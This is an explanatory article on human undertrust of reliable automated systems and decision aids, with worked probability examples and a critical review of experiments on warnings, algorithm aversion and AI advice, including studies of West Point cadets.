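# Undertrust in Automated Systems: When Operators Override Reliable Machines, and the USS Vincennes and USS John S. McCain Accidents

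## What does it mean to trust a machine too little?

In July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a merchant ship, and ten sailors died. The Vincennes carried Aegis, the Navy's computerised system for tracking aircraft and missiles and directing weapons at them, and the McCain had computerised steering. Scholars have argued ever since over whether the crews trusted these machines too much or too little.

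Undertrust means trusting a machine less than its performance warrants. Overtrust means trusting it more than that, and calibrated trust matches the machine's reliability, ideally case by case. These terms describe the trust of an operator, the person who uses or supervises an automated system and can act against its output. Some of these systems, such as autopilots, act by themselves. Others, called decision aids, give the operator information or advice and leave the decision to them.

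### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the vocabulary dates to 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley, two researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), used four terms to describe how people deal with automation. Use means voluntarily switching an automated function on or off. Misuse means relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it poorly or biases their decisions. Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse means that designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so showing that an operator neglected a useful machine does not establish who was at fault.

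*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, gives examples of operators trusting machines too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

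Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and even a good detector can produce many of them. Suppose that one check in every 1,000 has a fault, and that the alarm catches 99 percent of faults but also sounds in 1 percent of checks without one. Over 100,000 checks, it will sound for 99 of the 100 faults and in 999 of the 99,900 checks without a fault. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, about one in eleven. An operator who has worked with this alarm for a year has good reason to assume that the next one is false, but she may still be wrong to ignore it. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, say that disuse occurs when relying on the aid would have maximised gains or minimised losses. If a missed fault means an explosion, a one-in-eleven chance of a fault is enough reason to investigate.

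### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

Undertrust is a state of mind that can lead to disuse, which is a behaviour. Lee and See make this distinction by defining trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. In their account, experience and available information shape a person's beliefs about the machine, and those beliefs support an attitude of trust. The attitude inclines her to form an intention, which she acts on if circumstances allow.

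Circumstances often keep an operator from acting on her trust in an automated function. She may mean to engage it but run out of time, or the effort of engaging it may outweigh the benefit. Her workload, self-confidence and grasp of the situation also affect what she does. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system she trusts little. In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. An operator's behaviour alone therefore doesn't show how much she trusts a system.

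Lee and See draw calibration as a graph, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the operator's trust on the vertical axis. On the diagonal, trust equals capability. The region above the diagonal is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and the region below it is what they label "distrust", which may lead to disuse. Two other properties of trust matter as much as its level. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. An operator who trusts a machine that is right 60 percent of the time about as much as one that is right 99 percent of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function, or to the machine's performance at a particular moment. An operator whose trust has low specificity may see one mode fail and lose confidence in the whole system, including the parts that work.

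The label "distrust" is ambiguous because people also use it for justified doubt about a machine. Peters and Visser (2023) argue in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* that users need a healthy amount of distrust alongside their trust, because willingness to rely on a system doesn't help a person notice when it is wrong. They and others call the region below the diagonal "undertrust". Distrust can then mean any doubt about a machine, justified or not, while undertrust means only doubt that goes further than the machine's performance justifies.

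### The four outcomes of advice

A machine's output is right or wrong, and the operator either follows it or does not. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) use names for the four combinations.

| | The operator follows the output | The operator sets the output aside |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is correct** | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding |
| **The output is wrong** | Detrimental adherence | Corrective overriding |

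Overtrust and automation bias tend to produce detrimental adherence, and undertrust tends to produce detrimental overriding. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output, or to act only when it gives a prompt, despite contrary evidence. However, the table classifies acts by their results, not their motives.

Experimenters get closer to the motive by asking for the participant's own answer before showing the machine's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that if person and machine agree from the start, the final answer does not clearly show whether the person relied on the machine. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only cases in which one of the two begins right and the other wrong. A participant's relative AI-reliance is how often she switches to the machine's advice when she began wrong and the advice was right. A low share means that she kept turning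 down help. Her relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her answer when she began right and the advice was wrong. A low share here is a sign of overreliance. Someone who accepts all advice scores perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second, so researchers report both.

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this kind of stepwise procedure. But in an accident, nobody writes down what a watch officer believed before the display changed, so investigators have to reconstruct it from logs and from the memories of people who now know the outcome.

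This is partly why the two kinds of override leave different records. When an operator rejects a wrong output and prevents a disaster, the incident is a machine error. It is clear what would have happened if she had not stepped in, and she has every reason to explain that she did not believe the machine, so her doubt goes on record as good judgment. When an operator rejects a correct output, no equipment has failed. The log shows an accurate output followed by a wrong action, and the label "human error" fits whether she disbelieved the display, misread it or never looked at it. Data recorders do not capture doubt, and an operator who has just contributed to a fatal accident may be reluctant to say that she doubted the machine.

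Indirect evidence suggests that people record overtrust and undertrust unevenly. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) used language models to sort 1,339 reported AI incidents by whether people had relied on a system without adequate checking. It did not count cases where people wrongly rejected a system, which is unsurprising in a paper about overreliance. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) observes that, of the studies it discusses that trace automation bias to overtrust, all but one leave out the opposite tendency. Neither paper compares how accident investigators classify the two kinds of override. If investigators classify undertrust as human error, official findings will understate it. Such vague classification also lets a writer looking for undertrust find it in almost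 any accident where the machine was right and the crew was wrong.

### What undertrust is not

Algorithm aversion is the concept closest to undertrust. It is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of human judgment even when the algorithm is more accurate, and researchers have studied it mostly in people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake. Undertrust and algorithm aversion often occur together. But a person can be averse to an algorithm without underrating it, because she may accept that it is more accurate and still think a human should make the decision. An operator can also undertrust a machine without preferring human judgment, as when she believes an old instrument over a better new one. Raees and Papangelis accordingly list algorithm aversion as one of several possible sources of underreliance.

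Another of their sources is a person's confidence in her own ability. Suppose an operator knows that an aid is right nine times in ten, believes that she is right 19 times in 20, and is in fact right seven times in ten. She will often override the aid and do worse as a result, because she overestimates herself even though she judges the machine correctly. *Knowing About Knowing* measures this kind of error by subtracting the number of answers participants got right from the number they thought they got right. In practice, this error is hard to distinguish from underestimating the machine, because people usually decide whether to rely on an aid by comparing it with themselves. In one of the experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, 23 percent of participants explained their disuse of an aid by saying that they trusted it less than they trusted themselves, which could reflect either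 error.

Undertrust is different from failing to notice an output or misreading it. An operator who acts on a misread display is relying on the machine as she understands it, and she may trust it completely. This distinction matters for the Vincennes, where crew members reported the opposite of what Aegis showed.

Finally, distrust is sometimes warranted. An operator who ignores a system that is usually wrong has calibrated trust, even if the system is right on one occasion and ignoring it causes harm. Lee and See's notion of specificity also applies here, because a system with a good overall record may have one mode that works badly. An operator who refuses to use that mode is not undertrusting the system.

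### When an accident counts as undertrust

Jovchevski and colleagues set conditions of this sort for the opposite failure. For them an error is automation bias only if evidence against the machine's output was available to the operator. A pilot who follows a faulty instruction when nothing in the cockpit contradicts it has made no biased decision, and they also exclude errors that stem from an unreasonable workload. Undertrust needs similar discipline. From the definitions, an accident counts as undertrust only if four things are true:

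1. The machine's output was correct.
2. The output reached the operator.
3. The machine's record warranted reliance on it.
4. The operator set the output aside because of doubt about the machine.

A driver's navigation app tells her to leave the main road because a bridge ahead is closed, but she stays on it. If the bridge was open, she was right to carry on. If her phone was muted in her bag, she never got the advice. If the app had already sent her around two nonexistent closures that week, her doubt was reasonable. If she believed the app but wanted to buy petrol before the bridge, she didn't stay on the road out of distrust. She undertrusted the app only if the bridge was closed, the app had a good record, and she heard the advice but ignored it because she thought the app was wrong again.

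The conditions differ in how hard they are to prove. Recorded data often show whether an output was correct. Whether it reached the operator depends on where the display was, what else was on it and how much time she had. The machine's record has to come from many occasions, since a poor system can be right once, and it should cover the particular function in the particular circumstances. Strictly, the record counts whether or not the operator knew of it, so someone who has never seen evidence that a machine is reliable may undertrust it without being to blame.

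An operator's doubt about the machine is the hardest part of undertrust to show. The best evidence is something the operator said or did before the accident, such as complaining about the system or habitually switching it off. A wrong act despite a correct output is weak evidence, because inattention, haste and misreading can produce the same act. Doubt can also lead an operator to stop looking at a display or switch off a function, so that the output never reaches her. She has then rejected the whole function rather than a single output, and an investigator has to show that she knew the function was available and declined it because she doubted it. The McCain accident raises this question because the crew was steering in a backup manual mode that bypassed some of the computer's safeguards.

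A set of slides from two US military laboratories shows how easily people can infer distrust from an operator's failure to use automation without checking that inference. *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017) reproduces Lee and See's graph with "reliance" on the axis where the original has "trust". One of its two cases is an Army Black Hawk helicopter that crashed at night in fog in 2015, killing seven Marines and four Louisiana Guardsmen. The crew became disoriented soon after takeoff. They set up the automatic hover function but engaged it far too late. The slides include the question "Why the reluctance to use automation?" and present the crash as a case of distrust, but they cite nothing the crew said or did that showed doubt about the hover function. Setting it up suggests, if anything, that the crew meant to use it. Disoriented pilots who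 run out of time fit Lee and See's description of people who trust a machine but fail to engage it.

The other case has better evidence of doubt. F-16 pilots fiercely resisted a system that takes control to prevent a collision with the ground, and its developers interviewed and surveyed them at length to win them over. By 2017 the system had four confirmed saves. It is less clear whether the early resistance was undertrust, because pilots who objected before the first save had little operating record to go by.

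## How can a reminder that machines fail lead operators to reject correct output?

An operator who has never seen a machine fail can still doubt it because an instructor or a manual has told her that it can fail. Even hearsay may be enough to change her trust in it. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted the effect.

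A general warning is a statement that a system can fail, without details of when or how. Such warnings are almost always true, and they are meant to stop operators from following wrong output. But they do not include an error rate, so the operator has to guess one. If she guesses too high, she will undertrust the machine.

### How a lower estimate changes a decision

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator on a warship thinks an approaching aircraft is 60 percent likely to be hostile. The identification system then correctly indicates that it is not. Under Bayes' rule, how much she should change her estimate depends on how accurate she believes the system is.

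Suppose the operator believes the system is right 95 percent of the time, for hostile and harmless aircraft alike. In 100 situations like this one, 60 aircraft would be hostile and 40 harmless. The system would wrongly clear 3 of the 60 and correctly clear 38 of the 40. Since 3 of the 41 cleared aircraft would be hostile, the probability that this one is hostile falls from 60 percent to about 7 percent. If she believes the system is right 70 percent of the time, she would expect it to clear 18 hostile aircraft and 28 harmless ones, so the probability falls only to about 39 percent. If she believes it is right 55 percent of the time, she would expect it to clear 27 hostile aircraft and 22 harmless ones, and the probability would still be about 55 percent.

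The output was equally correct each time. But if the operator believes that the system is right only 55 percent of the time, she still thinks the aircraft is more likely hostile than not, so she keeps her decision even after understanding the output and taking it into account. In this example, an output that contradicts her first impression changes her verdict only if she trusts the machine more than she trusts that impression. If she is 60 percent sure, she has to believe that the machine is right more than 60 percent of the time, and if she is 90 percent sure, more than 90 percent. The same warning therefore does more harm to an operator who has nearly made up her mind.

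An operator's response also depends on the stakes. If a missed attacker could sink the ship, she might treat any aircraft with at least a 30 percent chance of being hostile as a threat. If she believes the system is right 70 percent of the time when it labels an aircraft as not hostile, she would still treat that aircraft as a threat.

This reasoning is sound. The operator undertrusts the system only if it is right more often than the warning has led her to think.

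### Errors prevented and errors caused

Judging whether a warning does more good than harm requires counting errors over many cases. In a second invented example, an operator and a machine face 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers. The machine is right in 950. The operator alone is right 80 percent of the time, and her errors are independent of the machine's. Before a general warning, she follows the machine blindly in 90 percent of cases and uses her own judgment in the rest. After the warning, she follows it in 60 percent, still without knowing which outputs are wrong.

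| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which she follows the machine | 900 | 600 |
| Errors from following wrong output | 45 | 30 |
| Errors after rejecting correct output | 19 | 76 |
| Errors when both are wrong and she uses her own judgment | 1 | 4 |
| **Total errors** | **65** | **110** |

As intended, the warning led her to make 15 fewer errors by following wrong output, but she made 57 more by rejecting correct output. For each case she took back from the machine, the chance of error rose from 5 percent to 20 percent. If she had always followed the machine, she would have made 50 errors. An organisation that counted only the errors from following wrong output would conclude that the warning had worked.

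The result reverses if the operator is more accurate than the machine. If she were right 97 percent of the time on her own, the same warning would cut her total errors from 48 to 42.

The result can also reverse if she can tell which outputs are wrong. Overriding a group of outputs reduces errors only if the machine's error rate in that group is higher than hers, which is 20 percent here. The warning led her to take back 300 more cases, which is too many for any selection to help. Even if those 300 had included all 45 wrong outputs that she used to follow, she would have replaced the machine's 45 errors with 60 of her own.

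### Willingness to follow and the ability to discriminate

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates an operator's general willingness to follow a machine from her ability to tell good output from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to advice from AI. In this theory, each output seems more or less credible to the operator. Correct outputs tend to seem more credible than wrong ones, but the two ranges of credibility overlap. She follows every output that seems more credible than some cut-off.

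Two rates describe what she does. H is the share of correct outputs that she follows, and F is the share of wrong outputs that she follows. From these come two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The first measure, d′, is her ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, and it is zero if she follows both equally often. The second, c, is the position of her cut-off. It is negative if she tends to follow the machine and positive if she tends to reject it.

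Berger and colleagues assume that people keep their answer when the machine agrees with it, so the operator's choice matters only when the two disagree. In the 1,000 invented cases, they disagree 230 times, with the machine right in 190 and the operator right in 40. In another 10 cases they agree on the wrong answer. Her total errors are therefore 10 + 40F + 190(1 − H), where F is the share of the 40 cases in which she switches to the machine's answer and H is the share of the 190 in which she does. The last row of the table adds an operator who has learned which outputs to doubt.

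| | H | F | d′ | c | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 | 65 |
| After a general warning | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.25 | 110 |
| After learning which outputs to doubt | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 41 |

The cut-off moves by a similar amount in the last two rows, but errors rise in one and fall in the other. A general warning gives the operator no information about which outputs are wrong, so it cannot directly raise d′. The best argument for it is that it may prompt her to check other evidence she had been ignoring, which could raise d′ indirectly.

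*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly divides lost payoff into two parts. Its benchmark is a rational person who must follow the AI as often as the real person does, but who picks the best cases in which to do so. The loss from following the AI too much or too little is the difference in payoff between this benchmark and a rational person who is free to choose how often to follow it. The real person's further shortfall below the benchmark is the loss from failing to tell when to follow the AI.

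People in real tasks often struggle to tell correct advice from wrong advice and also lean towards rejecting it. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, Berger and colleagues found that people adopted correct advice that contradicted them in only 34 percent of cases, and wrong advice in about 20 percent. Those rates give a d′ (discrimination) of about 0.4 and a c (bias towards rejection) of about 0.6.

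People can follow an AI too little, or they can fail to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, and which problem matters more depends on the task. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, so they would have gained a lot by following it more. When people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, they were right 88 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. Their cut-off for accepting the AI's answer was already close to neutral, so they could have made large gains only by getting better at telling when it was right. A general warning that the AI can fail would probably do more harm in the hotel review task.

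### Why trust can fall too far

One possible reason a reminder would lower an operator's estimate by more than the arithmetic justifies is that people expect machines to be perfect. Researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes two parts of it: high expectations of automation, and an all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. In earlier research the paper reviews, only the all-or-none belief predicted how much trust people lost after an error.

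High expectations alone may not be the problem. An operator with an all-or-none belief, who thinks a machine either works or doesn't, may hear that a machine can fail and class it with those that don't work, even if it is right 95 percent of the time. This is an inference, because the research concerned errors that had happened, not warnings. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that the same all-or-none belief may be why people often underestimate imperfect aids. It also cites research finding that aids can do more harm than good when their reliability drops below about 70 to 75 percent. An operator who mistakes a good aid for one this unreliable has a sensible reason to ignore it.

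Trust also falls faster than it recovers. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people rated their trust in a decision aid from 0 to 100 after each of 40 trials. On average, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points, and a correct one raised it by only 1.2 to 1.9. Correct recommendations raised trust least when participants had already chosen the right answer themselves, so a skilled operator may regain trust especially slowly. The participants got feedback after every trial, but an operator who responds to a warning by switching a function off no longer sees it succeed, so she gets no evidence that could restore her trust.

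### Self-confidence

An operator who loses some trust in a machine may still follow it if she trusts herself even less. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant with manual and automatic control. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators switched to manual. But when disturbances impaired manual control, very few switched to automatic, and operators stayed in manual even when this led to catastrophic failure.

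In 1994 Lee and Moray reported that operators use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and choose manual control when the reverse is true. Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) supports the idea that both attitudes matter. In experiments with the same kind of plant, a model based on trust, self-confidence and individual bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers.

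If operators do make this comparison, a warning could have no effect up to a point and a large effect beyond it. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) presents a formal model of lie detection in which learning an AI's true accuracy changes whether a person follows it only if her estimate of the AI's accuracy rises above or falls below her own accuracy. By the same logic, an operator who thinks she is right 80 percent of the time would keep following a machine if a warning cut her estimate of its accuracy from 95 to 85 percent, but would stop if the warning cut it to 75 percent.

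Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, found evidence against the idea that people decide whether to use an aid by comparing their trust in it with their confidence in themselves. They had 80 students sort intact products from faulty ones with an aid that was either better or worse at the task than they were. Students with the better aid trusted it about as much as themselves and underused it, as the idea would predict. But students' trust in an aid modestly predicted how much they used it, while their self-confidence did not. Those with the worse aid trusted it less than themselves but still followed it part of the time, which made them less accurate than they were alone.

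Wiczorek and Meyer propose that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they give its advice some weight but also feel that they should contribute. If so, people would override a good aid to some extent even without a warning, and a warning would strengthen that tendency. However, the plant operators chose a mode of control, while the students judged one product at a time and could follow some of the advice. Self-confidence may matter more when people decide whether to switch a function on or off.

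### Alarms and silence

Operators also can't tell from a general reminder whether the machine tends to raise false alarms or to miss real threats. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that trust in a warning system may have two dimensions: compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is holding back when it is silent. This sense of reliance is narrower than Lee and See's.

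Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, later analysed how people should respond to warnings. Compliance with an alarm should depend on how often alarms are real, so false alarms should reduce it. Misses should reduce reliance on silence, because they make silence a less dependable sign that nothing is wrong. An alarm system can be much more accurate when silent than when it sounds. With the fault alarm described earlier, only about one alarm in eleven was real, but all but one of the 98,902 silent checks were correct.

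False alarms from one cue can lead people to undertrust a different cue that is usually right. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red cue indicated that the digit was there or a green cue indicated that it was not. In two of the four groups, the green cue was right 90 percent of the time, while the red cue was right 95 percent of the time in one group and 75 percent in the other. The students with the more accurate red cue relied on the green cue, but those with the less accurate red cue showed no reliance on it.

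In the other two groups, a less accurate green cue did not significantly affect compliance with the red one, although groups of about 15 are too small to rule out a modest effect. All four groups would have discriminated better by simply following the cues.

One explanation Wiczorek and colleagues offer is that people fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them less willing to rely on an all-clear. In the first example, the identification system gave an all-clear. An operator who has heard that the system gives false alarms may discount its all-clears too, although false alarms are no reason to doubt them.

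## What do experiments show about warnings and witnessed errors?

The best-known experiments on trust in fallible machines study people who have watched a machine fail. A sailor who has only been warned in a briefing may react differently. Someone who watches an aid miss 10 targets out of 200 also sees it get 190 right, so she could work out an error rate if she kept count, but a sailor can't work one out from a general warning.

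### People who see the machine err

In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students searched pictures of terrain for a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated or human aid. They rated the automated aid more highly in questionnaires but underused it more often than the human aid during the task. They also tended to rely on themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the gap between opinion and behaviour to the perfect automation schema, which makes a machine's mistakes stand out more than a person's.

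In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues reported three more studies with the same kind of task. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they were told why it might err. That explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it.

This result doesn't fit a simple version of the claim about reminders, because an explanation of why a machine errs is also a reminder that it errs, and here it protected trust. But the explanation raised trust and reliance even when they were not warranted. It seems to have made students more willing to follow the aid, whether or not it made them better at choosing when to follow it.

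*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced that term and reported five experiments in which people chose whether to tie their bonus to an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. One task was to use application files to predict how well business students would do. Before choosing, participants watched forecasts being made by the algorithm, the human, both or neither. Those who had watched the algorithm were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat the human. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

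Choosing a forecaster that one has just seen lose is about as clear a case of undertrust as a laboratory can produce. The result's implications for reminders that an algorithm can err are less clear. Participants who had not watched the algorithm presumably knew that it could miss, yet they were more willing to bet on it than people who had seen it miss. General awareness of fallibility therefore reduced trust less than seeing actual errors did, although nobody in these experiments was trying to make that awareness vivid.

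Most of the errors that operators witness in real jobs are false alarms. According to the "cry wolf" account, people who hear many false alarms stop responding to real ones, or respond late. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for this effect in field data, analysing aircraft tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts of a possible mid-air conflict, 45 percent of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that they were ignoring true alerts or answering more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

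Controllers at the noisier centres were mostly ignoring false alerts, as a well-calibrated operator does, so a count of unanswered alerts alone would have wrongly suggested that they undertrusted the system. They could ignore false alerts because they had their own view of the traffic and did not depend on the alert to find a conflict. An operator with no second source of information can't sort alarms this way. The study was also observational, and centres may differ in more than their false alerts, so it doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect elsewhere. But it shows that professionals can work with a system that is wrong nearly half the time and still benefit from its correct warnings.

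### People who only read a description

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how a description of an adviser affects people who have not seen it fail. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft. In most of these ten rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer.

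Horowitz and Kahn labelled the adviser either as one that "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or as one "still undergoing testing and being trained" to do so. They made its advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the label.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The better label raised this rate by 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an AI and by 1.6 points when it was a human. The advice was right about half the time and there were only two possible answers, so it would have contradicted the first answer in about half the rounds. If people changed their answer only when contradicted, they accepted about 46 percent of the advice that contradicted them, and the better label raised that figure by three or four points. The effect is small, though statistically clear in a sample this large.

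The label mattered more to participants who had done well in practice. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer about 20 percent of the time when the AI was labeled well tested and 16 percent when it was labeled still under test. Those who had done badly in practice changed theirs at about the same rate with either label. This fits the idea that a warning about a machine has most effect on operators who have reason to trust their own judgment. The label also mattered more to people whose general trust in AI was above the median. Neither comparison was randomized, so skilled or trusting people may differ from the others in other ways too.

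"Still undergoing testing" is a stronger statement than "can fail", because any system can fail but only some are unfinished. The experiment also had no group that got advice without a label, so it can't show whether the poor label lowered reliance, the good one raised it, or both.

### The West Point experiment

Trained military personnel might respond differently from the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

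| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 236 | 702 |
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, adviser "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser "still under test" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer, all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

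Cadets changed their answer almost twice as often when the adviser was labeled well tested as when it was labeled still under test, while the label made almost no difference to the public. Cadets changed their answer about as often for an AI adviser as for a human one (6.5 against 6.1 percent). They were responding to what they had read about testing, and the "still under test" label seems to have made them cautious about advice in general, not just advice from machines.

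The switching rates in the table look inconsistent. Cadets can't have changed their answer 14 percent of the time overall if they changed it 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was labeled tested and 4.6 percent when it was labeled untested. Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the two label rates add up to 13.1 percent for the cadets and 23.1 percent for the public, which is close to the overall figures. Most likely, each label rate is a share of all rounds with advice, not only of the rounds with that label. Cadets would then have changed their answer about 17 percent of the time for the tested adviser and 9 percent for the untested one, and the public about 23 percent of the time for both, which is about twice the rates in the table. The ratio between the cadets' two rates is the same on either reading.

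The paper reports the label's effect for correct and wrong advice combined, so it doesn't show whether cadets who read "still undergoing testing" were turning down good advice or bad. A rough calculation suggests that much of it was bad. Suppose a cadet's first answer was right 77 percent of the time, as in practice, and the advice was right half the time. In 1,000 rounds, the advice would contradict her 500 times, and it would be wrong in 385 of those. A label that made her stick to her first answer would then have prevented more errors than it caused. The real rounds were harder than practice, so the true balance was probably less favourable to the label. Still, advice that is right half the time on a question with two answers is no better than a coin toss, so an operator loses nothing on average by discounting it, and the label result is not evidence of undertrust.

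Kahn and colleagues report the rejection of correct AI advice in a separate analysis of the five easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft's features against a guide. They count a round as automation bias if the respondent changed her answer to match wrong advice, and as algorithm aversion if the advice was correct and she did not change her answer to match it. By this count, aversion was about five times as common as automation bias among the public and eleven times as common among the cadets. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but the two groups had nearly the same rate of aversion.

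That aversion rate is probably far too high. A respondent who kept her first answer counts as averse, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. A bigger problem, judging by the number of rounds, is that the analysis seems to include almost every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the advice agreed with the respondent from the start. Someone who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would then count as averse to algorithms. With 702 people, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice, and the analysis of the public covers 1,592. For the cadets, the expected number is about 524 and the actual number is 516.

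A later part of the paper supports this reading. When Kahn and colleagues look only at rounds with wrong advice, they estimate from their model that 8.3 percent of cadets' answers and 18.2 percent of the public's followed it. These rates are about twice the earlier ones, as we would expect if roughly half of the rounds in the earlier analysis had wrong advice. The other half would have had correct advice, so an aversion rate of 44 percent of all rounds would mean that people turned down nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. It is hard to believe that most of those were real rejections. The finding that cadets accepted less wrong advice than the public still holds, but we can't learn much from the finding that they rejected as much correct advice.

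The two groups are also hard to compare. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become an everyday tool. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison holds because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is reasonable for the task itself, but people's expectations of an "AI algorithm" may well have changed in those three years. The cadets were also more often male (72 percent against 43) and more often had a scientific or technical education (59 percent against 36), and all of them attended a single American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries. Most importantly, the cadets were much better at the task. People who are right 77 percent of the time have more reason to keep their answers than people who are right 52 percent of the time, whatever either group thinks of AI. The cadets still followed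 wrong advice less often after the regression controlled for practice scores, but it can't control for every difference between the groups.

None of this affects the comparison between labels, because the same cadets read both, in random order. But it does limit what the study can show about military training. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the study as evidence that training works, but nobody assigned cadets to trained and untrained groups. Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

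### Warnings attached to AI advice

Several researchers have recently attached warnings to advice from AI chatbots. The experiment that comes closest to supporting the claim about reminders is small. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight mathematical puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the students had read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 had read only a short general introduction.

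Students who had read a warning about ChatGPT's limits followed 49 percent of its wrong recommendations, compared with 56 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rejected 37 percent of its correct recommendations, about twice the other group's 19 percent, and that difference was statistically significant.

Rejecting wrong advice did not help the students much either. They had to decide whether to use ChatGPT's answer before giving their own, and of the 69 times they rejected a wrong answer, they then found the right one only 22 times. If both groups solved puzzles at that rate, the students with the longer text would have made about 4.8 errors in eight puzzles and the others about 4.2. The design made rejection especially risky because it removed ChatGPT's answer from the options once a student declined it, so a student who rejected a correct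 answer could not choose it later.

With 36 students, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Puppart and Aru also excluded five people who read the warning text in under 30 seconds. They applied this cutoff only to readers of that text, so the remaining groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they had read. The text also included screenshots of mistakes, which put its readers partway between being told that a machine errs and seeing it err.

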